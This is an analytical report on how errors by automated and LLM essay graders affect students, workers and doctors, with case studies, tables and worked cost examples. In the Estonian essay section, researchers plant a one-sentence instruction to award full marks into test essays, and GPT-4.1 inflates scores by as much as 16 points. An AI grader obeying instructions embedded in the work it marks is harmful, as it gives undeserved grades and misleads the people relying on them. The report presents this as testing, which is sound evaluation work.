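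Money also affects which tests get rescored. A district pays $50 for each requested rescore that leaves the score unchanged. Dallas requested rescores of more than 5,100 reading tests in 2026, and 34% received higher scores, so the other 66% could have cost it about $168,000. Dallas officials estimated that requested and automatic rescores together helped five schools get better state ratings. Another district, North East, decided not to request rescores because it thought they wouldn't help its scores or ratings. A student with a wrong mark in North East therefore had less chance of a correction than a similar student in Dallas.

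The results from earlier years in Dallas look worse. The district told GovTech's *New Jersey to Use AI to Score Standardized Writing Tests* that scores rose on 44% of 4,600 rescored tests in 2024 and on nearly 40% in 2025. Among the third-grade tests it sent back, 85% received higher scores. Staff may have been very good at picking out wrong scores, or the engine may have had a particular problem with young children's writing, but the data don't show which. The 4,600 tests exceed the state's total of 2,758 reading requests for spring 2024, so the two counts must cover different subjects, dates or types of request.

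Some of the raised scores probably reflect ordinary disagreement between markers. In 2026, humans had given 42% of the scores that the state later raised, and the engine had given 58%. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that humans decided about 28% of the scores and the engine alone decided 72%. If the split was similar in 2026, a human's score was nearly twice as likely as the engine's to be raised on review. The Texas system sends humans the unusual and borderline answers, which are harder to mark, so this difference doesn't show that the engine was more accurate.

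Human rescoring also mainly corrects marks that are too low. Schools have little reason to challenge a mark that looks too high. Texas automatically rescores essays for students one point below the next performance level, which again helps only those who may have got too little. Marks that are too generous mostly stand, so a count of raised scores gives almost no information about them.

A separate correction in 2026 gave extra credit to even more students, about 27,200, after staff reviewed very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the engine had not scored any of these answers, so replacing it with people would not remove all scoring errors. The review was part of the state's annual checks, so students didn't have to rely on a teacher suspecting a mistake.

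### New Jersey, 2026

New Jersey introduced new state tests in spring 2026, and software scores most of the writing. The contractor, Cambium, assumed that about 25% of written answers would go to human scorers, including those that the system flags as unusual or borderline. That would be more than the year before, when software alone scored about 90% of essays. But around 2016, a person and a program both scored every piece of writing, and a second person read it if the two scores were far apart.

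The writing test in this system has only one extended task, so that essay matters a lot. High school students take a version that classifies them as "Graduation Ready" or "Not Yet Graduation Ready". Those who fall short can use other approved tests or a portfolio instead, according to the New Jersey Department of Education's *NJSLA-Adaptive and NJGPA-Adaptive Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A student who is wrongly failed can therefore still graduate, but may have to do months of extra work.

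The state scheduled the 2026 exam for March 16 to April 1 and released the results on August 17. By then, the student might no longer have had the teacher most likely to notice a strange score.

In English, 75.1% of students were graduation ready, down 6.2 percentage points from 2025, according to NJ21st's *New Test, New Rules* (2026). The test had changed, and software had already scored most of the essays in 2025, so the drop isn't evidence of harsher automated marking. Steve Beatty, president of the state's largest teachers' union, wants a person to check the writing of every student who fails. On these figures, that would mean rereading about a quarter of the exit-exam essays, the ones where a mistake would harm a student most.

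### Which engines are generative?

The Texas and New Jersey engines aren't generative AI, so they work differently from the LLMs in most of the research on AI grading.

| State and year | Contractor for the engine | Generative? | Answers scored by humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2025 | Cognia | Unclear | 10%, as a check |
| Texas, 2024 | Cambium | No | About 28% |
| New Jersey, 2026 | Cambium | No | About 25% expected |

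The Texas engine measures features of an answer, including grammar, spelling, sentence variety and meaning. Two statistical models, trained on human scores for the same question, use those features to predict the score, and the system combines their predictions. It doesn't write comments. Some answers, such as essays of eight words or fewer and essays at least 80% copied from the test materials, get an automatic zero that no human reviews. Most of these zeros are probably right, but a wrong one would again go uncorrected unless somebody outside the system noticed it.

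An LLM doesn't normally retrain itself between answers, so Texas officials drew a poor distinction when they said that their engine differs from ChatGPT because it doesn't "learn" from one answer to the next. Texas also retrained its engine during the 2024 testing period, using new answers that humans had scored, and then rescored everything.

In Massachusetts, the department said the software scored essays using examples that humans had marked. This could describe either a program trained on those essays or an LLM with sample essays in its prompt. The state cases are therefore useful evidence of how errors reach learners and who finds them, but they provide little evidence of how often a current LLM would make them.

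### The cost of just missing a grade

Researchers can estimate what a wrong result does to a learner by comparing students just above and just below a grade boundary, a method called regression discontinuity. *Entry through the narrow door* (Machin, McNally and Ruiz-Valenzuela, 2020) uses it to study 16-year-olds in England who took the GCSE exam in English language in June 2013. GCSEs come at the end of compulsory schooling, and many colleges and employers wanted at least a grade C in English. Marks ran from 0 to 300, with grade C starting at 180. A student with 179 is almost the same as one with 180, so a sudden difference in what happens to them later is probably due to the grade. Comparing everyone who passed with everyone who failed wouldn't isolate the effect of the grade, because the two groups differ in ability.

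Re-marks complicated the comparison. Schools could pay roughly £40 to have a script marked again, and they requested a review for more than 60% of students just below the boundary. Only 12% of all reviewed students in the study's main sample moved up to a C. The researchers therefore used each student's original mark to separate luck from the school's decision to ask for a review. In simplified form, their estimate is

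$$\text{effect of a C} = \frac{\text{jump in the outcome at 180 marks}}{\text{jump in the share who end up with a C at 180 marks}}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a quarter of students just below 180 eventually get a C, compared with all of those just above it. If college enrolment jumps by 6 percentage points at the boundary, the estimated effect of a C is 6 divided by 0.75, or 8 percentage points. In the real data, the students' primary-school results showed no jump at the boundary, which supports the assumption that students landed on one side or the other by chance.

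Just missing a C made students at least 9 percentage points less likely to enrol in a higher-level qualification by age 19, according to The Irish News (2018), which reported on an earlier version of the study by Machin and colleagues. Machin and colleagues also found that these students were less likely to start tertiary education by 19 and more likely to have left education by 18 without a job or training place.

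Few of the students in this cohort who missed a C got one by retaking the exam. Only 29% retook it within two years, and 45% of those succeeded, so about 13% of the whole group got a C this way. Colleges didn't routinely receive exact marks, so they couldn't tell a student who had missed by one mark from a much weaker one. Sharing the marks would have been an easy way to limit the harm.

### Teachers' discretion and polluted exam days

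Diamond and Persson (2016) studied a national mathematics test for ninth-graders in Sweden, where teachers had some discretion over the marks. More scores than expected fell just above the grade boundaries, a sign that teachers had raised some students' marks to get them over. The researchers estimated what the distribution would have looked like without this help, then compared students' later outcomes. Students whose marks were raised were more likely to get the mathematics grade needed for high school, did better once there, and had higher incomes at 23.

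The extra marks hadn't taught the students any mathematics. Diamond and Persson suggest that a better grade gave students more confidence, or led later teachers to grade them more favourably. If so, a wrong mark can become partly true, and a learner who gets too low a mark may end up learning less.

Ebenstein, Lavy and Roth (2016) used air pollution in Israel to study how bad luck in exams affects students later. Students take several school-leaving exams on different days, so the researchers could compare the same student's results on cleaner and dirtier days. Students did worse when there were more fine particles in the air. Those exposed to more pollution on their exam days later had less post-secondary education and lower earnings. Pollution lowered the marks that universities saw, even though a few bad days shouldn't change how able someone is.

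### How much of this applies to AI errors?

The consequences of a grade carry over most directly to AI grading, because a college that requires a C will refuse a student with a D whether the cause was a harsh examiner, a polluted exam hall or a fault in an AI grader. But the English estimate applies to students close to a grade boundary, so it can't be multiplied by the 1,400 essays in Massachusetts. Many of those pupils may have been far from any cut score, and their tests led to different decisions.

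The consequences also vary between education systems. Clark and Martorell (2014) found that students who just passed American high school exit exams later earned no more than those who just failed. New Jersey's alternative routes to graduation could likewise reduce the harm of a wrong fail. A wrong pass can both help and harm a student. In New York, Dee and colleagues (2019) found that lifting a student's score over a boundary made the student more likely to graduate but less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. In safety training, a wrong pass can also endanger other people.

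AI grading errors could be worse than bad luck in that they may recur. A student who sat an exam on a polluted day will probably have cleaner air at the retake, but an AI grader that underrates a student's writing style may do so again.

A grader that is equally harsh on everyone may do less harm if officials set the cut score after the exam. English exam boards do this, partly by inspecting scripts and analysing the results, so they could lower a grade boundary if all the marks were too low. A course with a fixed pass mark can't make that correction. Moving the boundary also wouldn't have helped the pupil in Lowell, whose score was wrong when nearly everyone else's was right.

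## What do grading errors do in workplace training and professional certification?

A wrong mark at work can deny a competent person pay, a promotion or a licence, or allow someone who isn't competent to do a dangerous job. AI graders already mark reports for professional certificates in cybersecurity, and some awarding bodies let assessors use them for vocational qualifications. None of the studies cited here followed workers after an AI grading error. The best evidence of harm comes from a medical exam in which a data-processing mistake, with no AI involved, gave 283 doctors the wrong result.

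### Where written answers count at work

Employers and training providers use written answers to assess judgement that multiple-choice questions can't easily test. Management students analyse cases, and compliance trainees explain what an employee should do about a suspicious payment. Vocational students write up evidence of their skills, and dental students explain how they would treat a patient.

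The consequences of a grading error depend on how the employer or regulator uses the mark. A pass on the tank question might be the last step before a supervisor lets a trainee work near storage tanks. Other marks count towards a promotion, a higher pay grade or a licence to practise.

A false fail is a failing result for a competent worker, who may lose income, standing with managers, or time to retraining. A false pass is a passing result for a worker who isn't competent. The people harmed are often colleagues, patients or customers, though the trainee who climbs into the tank with a wet cloth may be the first to die. False passes are also less likely to be discovered, because workers who pass have little reason to question the mark.

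### Choosing a cut score by the cost of each error

The cut score should reflect the harm caused by both errors. In an invented example, 200 trainees answer the tank question, and a practical drill later shows who is competent.

| Mark | Competent trainees | Trainees who aren't competent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 30 | 8 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 |
| 5 | 60 | 2 |

Suppose a false fail costs the employer £200 in retraining and a false pass costs £2,000 on average, for example because it carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £2 million accident.

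| Cut score | False fails | False passes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 26 | £52,400 |
| 3 | 10 | 14 | £30,000 |
| 4 | 40 | 6 | £20,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 2 | £24,000 |

A cut score of four costs the least, even though it fails 40 competent people. If the same marks came from a course on expense claims, where a false pass also cost £200, a cut score of three would cost the least.

The general rule is to pass people with a given mark if the share of them who are competent, *p*, satisfies

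$$p > \frac{\text{cost of a false pass}}{\text{cost of a false pass} + \text{cost of a false fail}}$$

For the tank course, the right-hand side is 2,000/2,200, or about 0.91. Trainees with four marks should pass, since 94% of them are competent, while those with three should fail, since only 79% of them are competent.

The cheapest cut score also depends on whose costs the employer counts. If each wrongly failed worker also loses a £1,500 bonus, a false fail costs £1,700 in total. A cut score of three then costs £45,000 and a cut score of four costs £80,000, so three is again the cheapest choice. It might be better to give trainees with three marks a practical test the same day, before anyone loses a bonus. That would make false fails much cheaper without letting more unsafe workers through.

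An AI grader that is too generous or too harsh can change the cut score in practice without anyone deciding to. If it gives everyone one mark too many, a cut score of four works like a cut score of three, and eight more trainees who aren't competent pass. If it gives everyone one mark too few, 60 more competent trainees fail. At the employer's original costs, the generous grader adds £10,000 and the harsh one £4,000.

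Some dangerous answers can still pass with a higher cut score. The trainee who planned to enter the tank with a wet cloth earned three marks, and would have earned a fourth by adding that other people should keep away from the opening. A safety course could fail any answer in which the trainee enters the tank, whatever the total mark.

### Working adults and a marketing case

There is little research on AI grading of workers' answers. At an American industrial psychology conference in spring 2026, researchers reported support for using generative AI to score open-ended answers in workplace training, as long as the tasks, rubrics and prompts were well designed. Their abstract contains no figures, so it doesn't show how often a worker would have got the wrong result.

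Takahashi, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Constructive Assessment with Large Language Models*, recruited 100 adults in Japan with an average of 20 years' work experience. The participants read a short case about a fitness company that made three mistakes in its marketing strategy. They had to identify each mistake and explain why it was wrong.

For each question, three instructors from the business school GLOBIS University marked the explanations as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o marked each explanation nine times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They tried one prompt with only the marking criteria and another that added examples of correct and incorrect answers.

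| Question | Agreement with instructors, criteria only | Agreement with examples added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 100% |
| 2 | 57% | 100% |
| 3 | 81% | 98% |

When given only the grading criteria, GPT-4o made different kinds of error on different questions. On the second question, the instructors accepted only 42% of the explanations that GPT-4o accepted. On the third, they accepted every explanation that GPT-4o accepted, but it rejected 27% of the explanations that they accepted. Making the grading stricter or more lenient across the whole test would have made one of these problems worse.

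GPT-4o rejected one correct explanation for using the phrase "user attributes" instead of the textbook term, "segmentation." Such errors could particularly affect experienced workers who understand the job but never learned the course's vocabulary.

The near-perfect results with examples should be read with more caution. The examples came from participants' answers and the instructors' marks, but it is unclear from the paper whether they included the same answers that GPT-4o was grading. If they did, GPT-4o could have copied the marks. The test was also small, with 22 to 52 explanations per question, all about one case.

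Such systems attract interest because they could save instructors time. The instructors spent about 17 hours marking 117 explanations and writing feedback on them. Without knowing which feedback came from GPT-4o, the participants found it about as convincing and useful as the instructors'. Nobody's job depended on the result, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone worked differently afterwards.

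### False passes in dental training

In *Calibration of AI large language models with human subject matter experts*, Hassanein, Hussein and colleagues (2026) had the versions of ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek-3 available in 2025 mark a real end-of-course exam at Ain Shams University in Cairo. The exam had nine questions on gum disease, and 262 students gave 2,358 short answers. Three experts also marked every answer out of 12, and the researchers compared the experts' agreed marks with the models' marks. The AI marks didn't affect the students' grades.

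| | DeepSeek-3 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation with the experts | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Marks within one point of the experts' | 62.4% | 44.1% |
| Marks more than three points out | 7.5% | 26.9% |
| Wrong category for answers near the pass–fail line | 33.3% | 51.5% |
| Incorrect answers given a passing mark | 18.5% | 37.1% |

Both models' average marks were within 0.2 points of the experts' average, so a college that checked only averages would have found nothing wrong. DeepSeek-3 had a slightly higher intraclass correlation than the 0.84 between the experts, but it passed nearly one in five answers that the experts considered incorrect. Both models tended to give the weakest answers too many marks. Noise in the experts' marks would produce some of this pattern, but probably not all, because three experts marked each answer.

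The rubric may also lead to false passes. It gives up to three points each for clarity, accuracy, completeness, and grammar and language. A clear, grammatical answer with no correct dentistry could get six points, just enough to avoid the "incorrect" category. Even an AI grader that followed this rubric perfectly could pass a student who would harm a patient.

The comparison also may not have used all 2,358 answers. Near the pass–fail line, the error rates of 51.5% and 33.3% match 17 and 11 out of 33. The reported p-values of 0.629 and 0.227 are values that an exact test can produce from 17 and 11 disagreements. Most of the category counts are multiples of 26.2, rounded to whole numbers, as if somebody had scaled up results from 90 answers to 2,358.

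If only 33 answers were near the line, both error rates have a margin of error of about 16 or 17 percentage points, and the study would be weak evidence about which model is safer for borderline students. The difference in overall agreement between the models is large enough that it would probably hold up even with 90 answers.

### A certificate with an AI grader

TryHackMe, which sells cybersecurity training, uses an LLM to grade the written reports in its professional certificates. Strzelec and Boldura described the system in a May 2025 post on the company's blog, *Inside TryHackMe's AI-Powered Certification Grading System*. The exams also contain questions with exact answers, which don't need an LLM.

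By their account, cybersecurity specialists write the criteria and sample reports, and each graded item has its own prompt. The company tests the prompts on good and bad reports, attempts to trick the grader, and irrelevant text such as pancake recipes. Staff review some results by hand, including those within five points of the pass mark.

Strzelec and Boldura report that the grader gives the same score to the same input in 72% of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.89 points on a 20-point scale. In one example, the grader scored the same report summary 50 times and gave it 12 points in 36 runs, 14 in 13 runs and 13 in one run.

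Those 50 scores have a standard deviation of 0.89, and 36 out of 50 is 72%. The company's general figures are therefore identical to the figures for this one example, and may describe a single report summary rather than the whole exam. The 72% is also the share of runs that gave the most common score. Two candidates who handed in this same summary would get the same score only about 59% of the time:

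$$0.72^2 + 0.26^2 + 0.02^2 \approx 0.59$$

The company also reports about 94% agreement with human graders, but it aims for scores within two points of the human score and tolerates gaps of up to four, which is a fifth of the marks on a 20-point scale. The company had not published detailed accuracy figures, so a candidate or employer couldn't work out how many people wrongly pass or fail.

This account is still unusually open. Strzelec and Boldura say that certification bodies with human graders don't publish how often those graders agree, so candidates can't easily tell whether a rival exam is more reliable. The developers of the situational judgement test described earlier also evaluated their own grader, but they published the results of altering hundreds of answers, so outsiders have more to check.

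### Rules for vocational assessors

In the UK, college and workplace assessors mark much of the work for vocational qualifications, overseen by awarding bodies. Two of these bodies have published guides on using AI for marks that count towards a qualification. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* requires assessors to review every submission in full and holds them accountable for the final mark. It also requires centres to train assessors, monitor the AI for errors and bias, explain their use of AI to learners, and let learners complain if they think it has led to an unfair result.

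City & Guilds accepts that reading every submission reduces the time that AI grading saves. The extra time may be justified for a plumbing or care qualification, because wrongly passing someone can put customers or residents at risk.

However, the guide lists documented testing of the AI before use only as something centres "could" do, so a centre can follow all the requirements without knowing whether its grader tends to pass weak work. Letting learners opt out of AI-assisted marking is also optional.

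NCFE's *Using AI with confidence* has almost the same text and requirements, so the two guides aren't independent evidence that the approach works. Neither guide contains data on how accurate the marks are when assessors follow the approach.

### What wrong results did to doctors

MRCP(UK) is a qualification that doctors in the UK need to train in medical specialties such as cardiology. In February 2025, the Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians, which runs the exams, announced that it had released wrong results for a written paper taken on 6 September 2023. Its *MRCP(UK) Part 2 2023/03 Diet results issue update* (2025) reports that almost one in five of the 1,451 candidates had received the wrong result, with 222 passing when they should have failed and 61 failing when they should have passed.

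*Independent Review of the Federation of Royal Colleges of Physicians* (McLachlan, 2025) describes a marking error in a multiple-choice exam that involved no AI. The Federation didn't want to give the real answers to the company that delivered the exam online, so it supplied a dummy key in which every answer was A. Staff should have removed the dummy key afterwards but instead added the correct answers to it. On about 80% of the questions, the software then gave a mark for A as well as for the correct answer.

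The scoring error raised the scores of candidates who sat the exam in the UK. The Federation uses UK candidates' performance to set the pass mark, so the pass mark rose slightly too. The 61 who wrongly failed had all sat the exam abroad, and the software had scored their answers correctly. Adjusting the pass mark after an exam can undo harsh marking, but here it made some candidates fail because another group's scores were too high. The same could happen if an AI grader marked only some of a course's learners too generously.

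The pass rate for UK graduates was a clear warning sign before the results came out. It was 96%, about three standard deviations above the average of 81.2% for the previous ten exams. When the chair of the exam board questioned it, staff suspected leaked questions, which had caused a similar jump in 2017. They found no sign of a leak, and the chair accepted their assurance that the results were normal. Staff found the error by chance 17 months after the exam, while investigating a different problem.

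The doctors who were wrongly failed told McLachlan they had paid for extra courses and used up annual leave to study. Some had taken jobs they wouldn't otherwise have chosen, or considered leaving medicine.

The false passes harmed doctors as well. The 222 had to retake the exam, although the Federation refunded their fees and gave them a free resit. Those already in higher specialty training could stay, but those applying for it lost their place in that recruitment round. Some had since become parents or started other qualifications, which made it harder to study. Others feared losing their jobs and then their right to stay in the country.

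In March 2025 the doctors' union, the BMA (2025), threatened to go to court over the withdrawn applications, which it said had caused significant financial loss. McLachlan says the training bodies held posts open so that these doctors could apply again later. Singh and Sharma (2026), writing for the union's resident doctors in *UKRDC response to publication of review into MRCP(UK) Part 2*, dispute this. They say many doctors had to move to another part of the country, and in January 2026 they were still asking for compensation.

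McLachlan heard from 50 of the affected doctors, all of whom chose to take part, so their accounts show what kinds of harm occurred but not how common each kind was.

The delay seems to have caused much of the damage. Many of the doctors had provisionally booked the next exam and would have taken it within months if they had known they had failed. An employer that discovers an AI grading error after a year faces a similar problem, because workers may have moved house or turned down other jobs based on the result.

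The Federation of the Royal Colleges of Physicians said the error created no new risk to patients, because consultants supervise doctors at this stage, so patients may have been better protected than the doctors. But a maintenance worker who wrongly passed the tank course may be unsupervised when a colleague collapses.

### Why an employer may not notice

The Federation could see that something was odd because more than a thousand people took the exam. Most company courses are much smaller. If 81% of trainees normally pass, at least 19 people in a course of 20 will pass by luck about one time in twelve, so an employer could learn very little from a 95% pass rate.

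A grader is also harder to calibrate when few people take a course. A specialist course may take several years to collect the 30 to 100 answers that Sunkavalli recommended. A training company could pool answers from many customers, but workers would benefit only if the company checked those answers properly and shared the results.

An employer often has more control over the result than a school does. It may choose the grader, set the cut score, keep the record and decide what happens to the worker. An automated company course may have nobody to catch grading errors, as the Massachusetts teacher did with the wrong essay scores. A worker who misses a promotion might never learn that an AI grade contributed to the decision.

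Even a worker who suspects an error may be unable to prove it without seeing the answer and the rubric. The employer may offer only a retake, which takes more of the worker's time and leaves the original mark on file. Laws such as the EU AI Act (covered in a later section) may give some workers more protection.

### The four-fifths rule

In the United States, a common first check for discrimination in employment tests is the four-fifths rule. It compares the pass rate of each racial, ethnic or sex group with that of the group that does best. If the ratio is below 0.8, officials generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the test disadvantages a group. Suppose 45% of one group and 60% of another pass an AI-graded promotion test:

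$$\frac{45\%}{60\%} = 0.75$$

The result is below 0.8, so the employer has a possible problem. This doesn't prove that the AI grader is biased, since human markers might have produced the same gap. It also doesn't make the test illegal by itself. Employers have traditionally been able to defend such a test by showing that it measures something the job requires, unless a less discriminatory test would work equally well.

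The rule is unreliable for small groups. If each group has 20 people, 45% is nine passes and 60% is twelve. One more pass in the first group would raise the ratio to 0.83, so a single wrong mark could decide whether the rule flags the test. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap this large.

The four-fifths rule can also miss large differences on tests that nearly everyone passes, as is common in compliance training. If 90% of one group and 99% of another pass, the ratio is 0.91 and the employer meets the rule, even though people in the first group fail ten times as often.

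The rule comes from the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, and its future is uncertain. In *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, Knappenberger (2026) reported for Courthouse News Service that the Justice Department had published an opinion on 9 June 2026 that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The department's lawyers argued that unequal results should create liability only when they indicate a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and that officials should presume that selection tests are related to the job.

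The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, plans to withdraw its part of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026, effective January 2027, and other agencies could continue to use the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. Employers should check whether a final rule has followed.

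Withdrawing the guidelines would leave the Civil Rights Act in force. The EEOC notes that the part of the Act covering employment lets it make binding regulations only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the agency, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Act still protects workers from AI tools that create unfair barriers, even when nobody intended to discriminate. The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, so an employer whose AI-graded test fails one group much more often than others could still lose a lawsuit.

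## Does a human check catch the errors?

A human check catches some of an AI grader's errors, but reviewers who see the AI's mark first tend to correct errors only partly. Checking only the answers the AI grades with low confidence saves more time, but it misses errors the AI makes consistently.

There are four main ways to combine human and AI marking:

- Full review: the AI marks every answer and a person checks every mark.
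- Parallel marking: a person and the AI mark every answer separately, and a second person settles large differences.
- Selective review: the AI marks alone, and a person marks only the answers that seem uncertain or important.
- AI checking: a person marks every answer, and the AI's marks serve only to point out possible mistakes.

### When the reviewer sees the AI's mark

City & Guilds requires full human review for vocational qualifications. In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou of Monash Business School sums up the usual answer to worries about AI as "don't worry, a human will check the AI's work".

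Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether a human check catches errors in a study of 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five parts were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. About half the teachers saw work with four correct parts, which deserved 8, so the suggestion was three points too low. The others saw work with one correct part, which deserved 2, so the suggestion was three points too high.

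The researchers also chose at random whether to tell teachers that the 5 came from a colleague or from an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
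| Too generous | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the suggestion was too harsh, the remaining gap was 22% larger under the AI label. That figure is the difference after adjusting for teachers' characteristics (0.30) divided by 1.38. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20, or about 14%. When the suggestion was too generous, the label made no measurable difference, but the interval is wide enough that an effect of 0.30 in either direction is possible.

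The extra gap under the AI label is a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, but it is small compared with the gap that remained under either label. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it still ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark, nearly half the original error. They may have adjusted too little from the suggested mark, which psychologists call anchoring. But no group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the gap may come from teachers who didn't think each part was worth exactly two points.

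The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their technological skills highly. The differences between these groups and the others are uncertain, but a school's most tech-savvy staff may not be its best checkers. The problem occurred even though the teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade.

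It isn't clear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues think teachers left harsh AI marks in place because they saw the system as competent and accountable. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The teachers gave these ratings only after marking, so we can't tell from them whether the explanation is right.

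### From a survey to a pile of scripts

The experiment made checking unusually easy. Teachers had one script, no time pressure and a list of what was right and wrong, whereas a real reviewer has to work that out from the answer. The researchers note that ambiguity and tiredness could make people rely on the AI more, or prompt them to think more independently.

In other ways the survey may have made teachers less careful than usual, because they didn't know the student and no student's result depended on the mark they gave. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in a real course. The same team registered another trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (2025), to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell good AI advice from bad.

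Experts can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, which didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. The researchers concluded that, unless people can correct these mistakes, it is usually better for either a person or the AI to handle each case alone. This result comes from radiology, but it supports having people mark answers without seeing the AI's mark.

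### Marking separately: the Estonian essays

In parallel marking, the human marks the work without seeing the AI's mark, so they can't be anchored by it. This saves time only if two people would otherwise mark the work, as in Estonia's national school-leaving exam. There, two examiners mark each upper-secondary essay without seeing each other's marks, and the student gets the average. If the two marks differ by more than 30%, a third examiner reads the essay.

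Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* that this happened to 5.5% of essays in 2023 and 8.5% in 2024. Appeals raised the mark in 51% of 69 cases in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024. As with the Texas rescoring requests, these rates are weak evidence about essays that were not appealed, but they show that double marking by people also leaves errors.

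The researchers tested whether an AI grader could replace one examiner. They used 1,545 essays from trial exams in 2024, each marked by two people on nine criteria worth up to three points each. The models graded each criterion in a separate prompt. The table shows how far the models' totals, out of 27, were from the human average and how many fell within the human range.

| Model | 9th grade: average difference | 9th grade: in range | 12th grade: average difference | 12th grade: in range |
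|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.0 | 68% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | +0.5 | 67% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.7 | 64% | +4.7 | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.1 | 61% | +1.7 | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −3.7 | 46% | – | – |

Karjus and colleagues conclude that the models were about as accurate as human examiners and that their scores always stayed within the human range, but the paper's own figures don't support the second claim. The range is also generous. Its bottom is the sum of the lower human mark on each criterion and its top is the sum of the higher marks, so it can be wider than the gap between the two examiners' totals. The models are now old, and newer ones might do better.

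A constant error can pass through parallel marking without setting off a third reading. Suppose GPT-4.1 replaced one of the two examiners for the 12th-grade essays. Its marks were 4.7 points too high on average, so the average of the two marks would be about 2.3 points too high:

$$\frac{0 + 4.7}{2} \approx 2.3$$

If the 30% rule refers to the maximum mark, only gaps above 8.1 points trigger a third reading, so most of these errors would go uncorrected. Telling GPT-4.1 to be less lenient only reduced its average error to 4.3. Calibrating the model on an anchor set before the exam would work better.

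A human reader can also catch manipulation. The researchers inserted a one-sentence instruction to give full marks into 100 of the 9th-grade essays. The totals GPT-4.1 gave rose by 6.4 points on average and by as much as 16. An examiner who read the essay would notice the instruction, but one who only glanced at the AI's mark and comments might not.

Parallel marking can't catch errors that the human and the AI share, such as giving extra credit for length. When their marks differ, the human isn't necessarily right. Han and Zheng (2026) compared an AI marker with four people on the same 97 assignments and found that the AI was more consistent and generally gave higher marks. The people's marks varied partly because they interpreted the rubric differently.

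### Sending uncertain answers to a person

Selective review needs a way to pick out the answers the AI may have marked wrongly. One method is to grade each answer many times and send it to a person if the marks differ.

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, call their version SURE. They tested it on 46 graduate students' answers to 130 questions from a programming course for psychologists. It works in four steps:

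1. Models grade each answer 20 times.
2. The most common mark becomes the provisional mark.
3. The share of runs that gave this mark becomes the certainty score.
4. If certainty is below 70%, a person marks the answer.

The researchers combined three small OpenAI models and sent uncertain answers to a person. They chose the 70% threshold using the first assignment and tested it on the other four. The method put 84% to 91% of students' assignment grades within the range that human markers gave, and saved roughly a quarter to just over half of the marking time. Without the human step, one student's grade was 3.2 points too low on a 10-point scale.

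They then tried larger models, with seven runs each. These are the results for the overall course grade.

| Grader | In human range before review | In human range after review | Marking time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 93% |
| GPT-5, Codestral and Llama 3.3 combined | 24% | 96% | About 40% |

GPT-5 alone put the grades of 40 of the 46 students (87%) within the human range, and the combination did so for 44 (96%). For one of the markers, GPT-5 alone cut the work from 748 minutes to 52, while the combination cut it to 432. The combination therefore took that marker over six hours longer to bring four more students' grades into the range, which may be worthwhile for a final exam but probably not for weekly homework.

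These results may overstate how well selective review works, because nobody regraded the flagged answers. The researchers replaced each flagged mark with one that a human marker had already given, chosen at random from up to four. The same markers' grades defined the human range, so using them to replace AI marks was almost certain to move grades into that range. The markers also hadn't seen the AI's marks, whereas a teacher who sees a provisional mark might stay too close to it.

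A clearer rubric can prevent some errors before anyone has to look for them. One rubric in the course deducted a point if the student didn't "explicitly mention division by zero", and GPT-4o often penalised answers that expressed the idea in other words. The rubric led to wrong marks for 45% of answers. After the researchers reworded it, 14% of answers got wrong marks, though the researchers had also switched to different models.

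### Why confident errors never raise a flag

Suppose an AI grader marks each of three answers to the tank question ten times, and the course sends an answer to a person if fewer than 70% of its marks agree.

| Answer | Fair mark | AI marks | Agreement | Sent to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear, complete answer | 5 | 5 every time | 100% | No |
| The "Get help" answer | 2 or 3 | 3 six times, 2 four times | 60% | Yes |
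| "Not go inside. Air is maybe bad and you fall also. Call help." | 3 | 2 every time | 100% | No |

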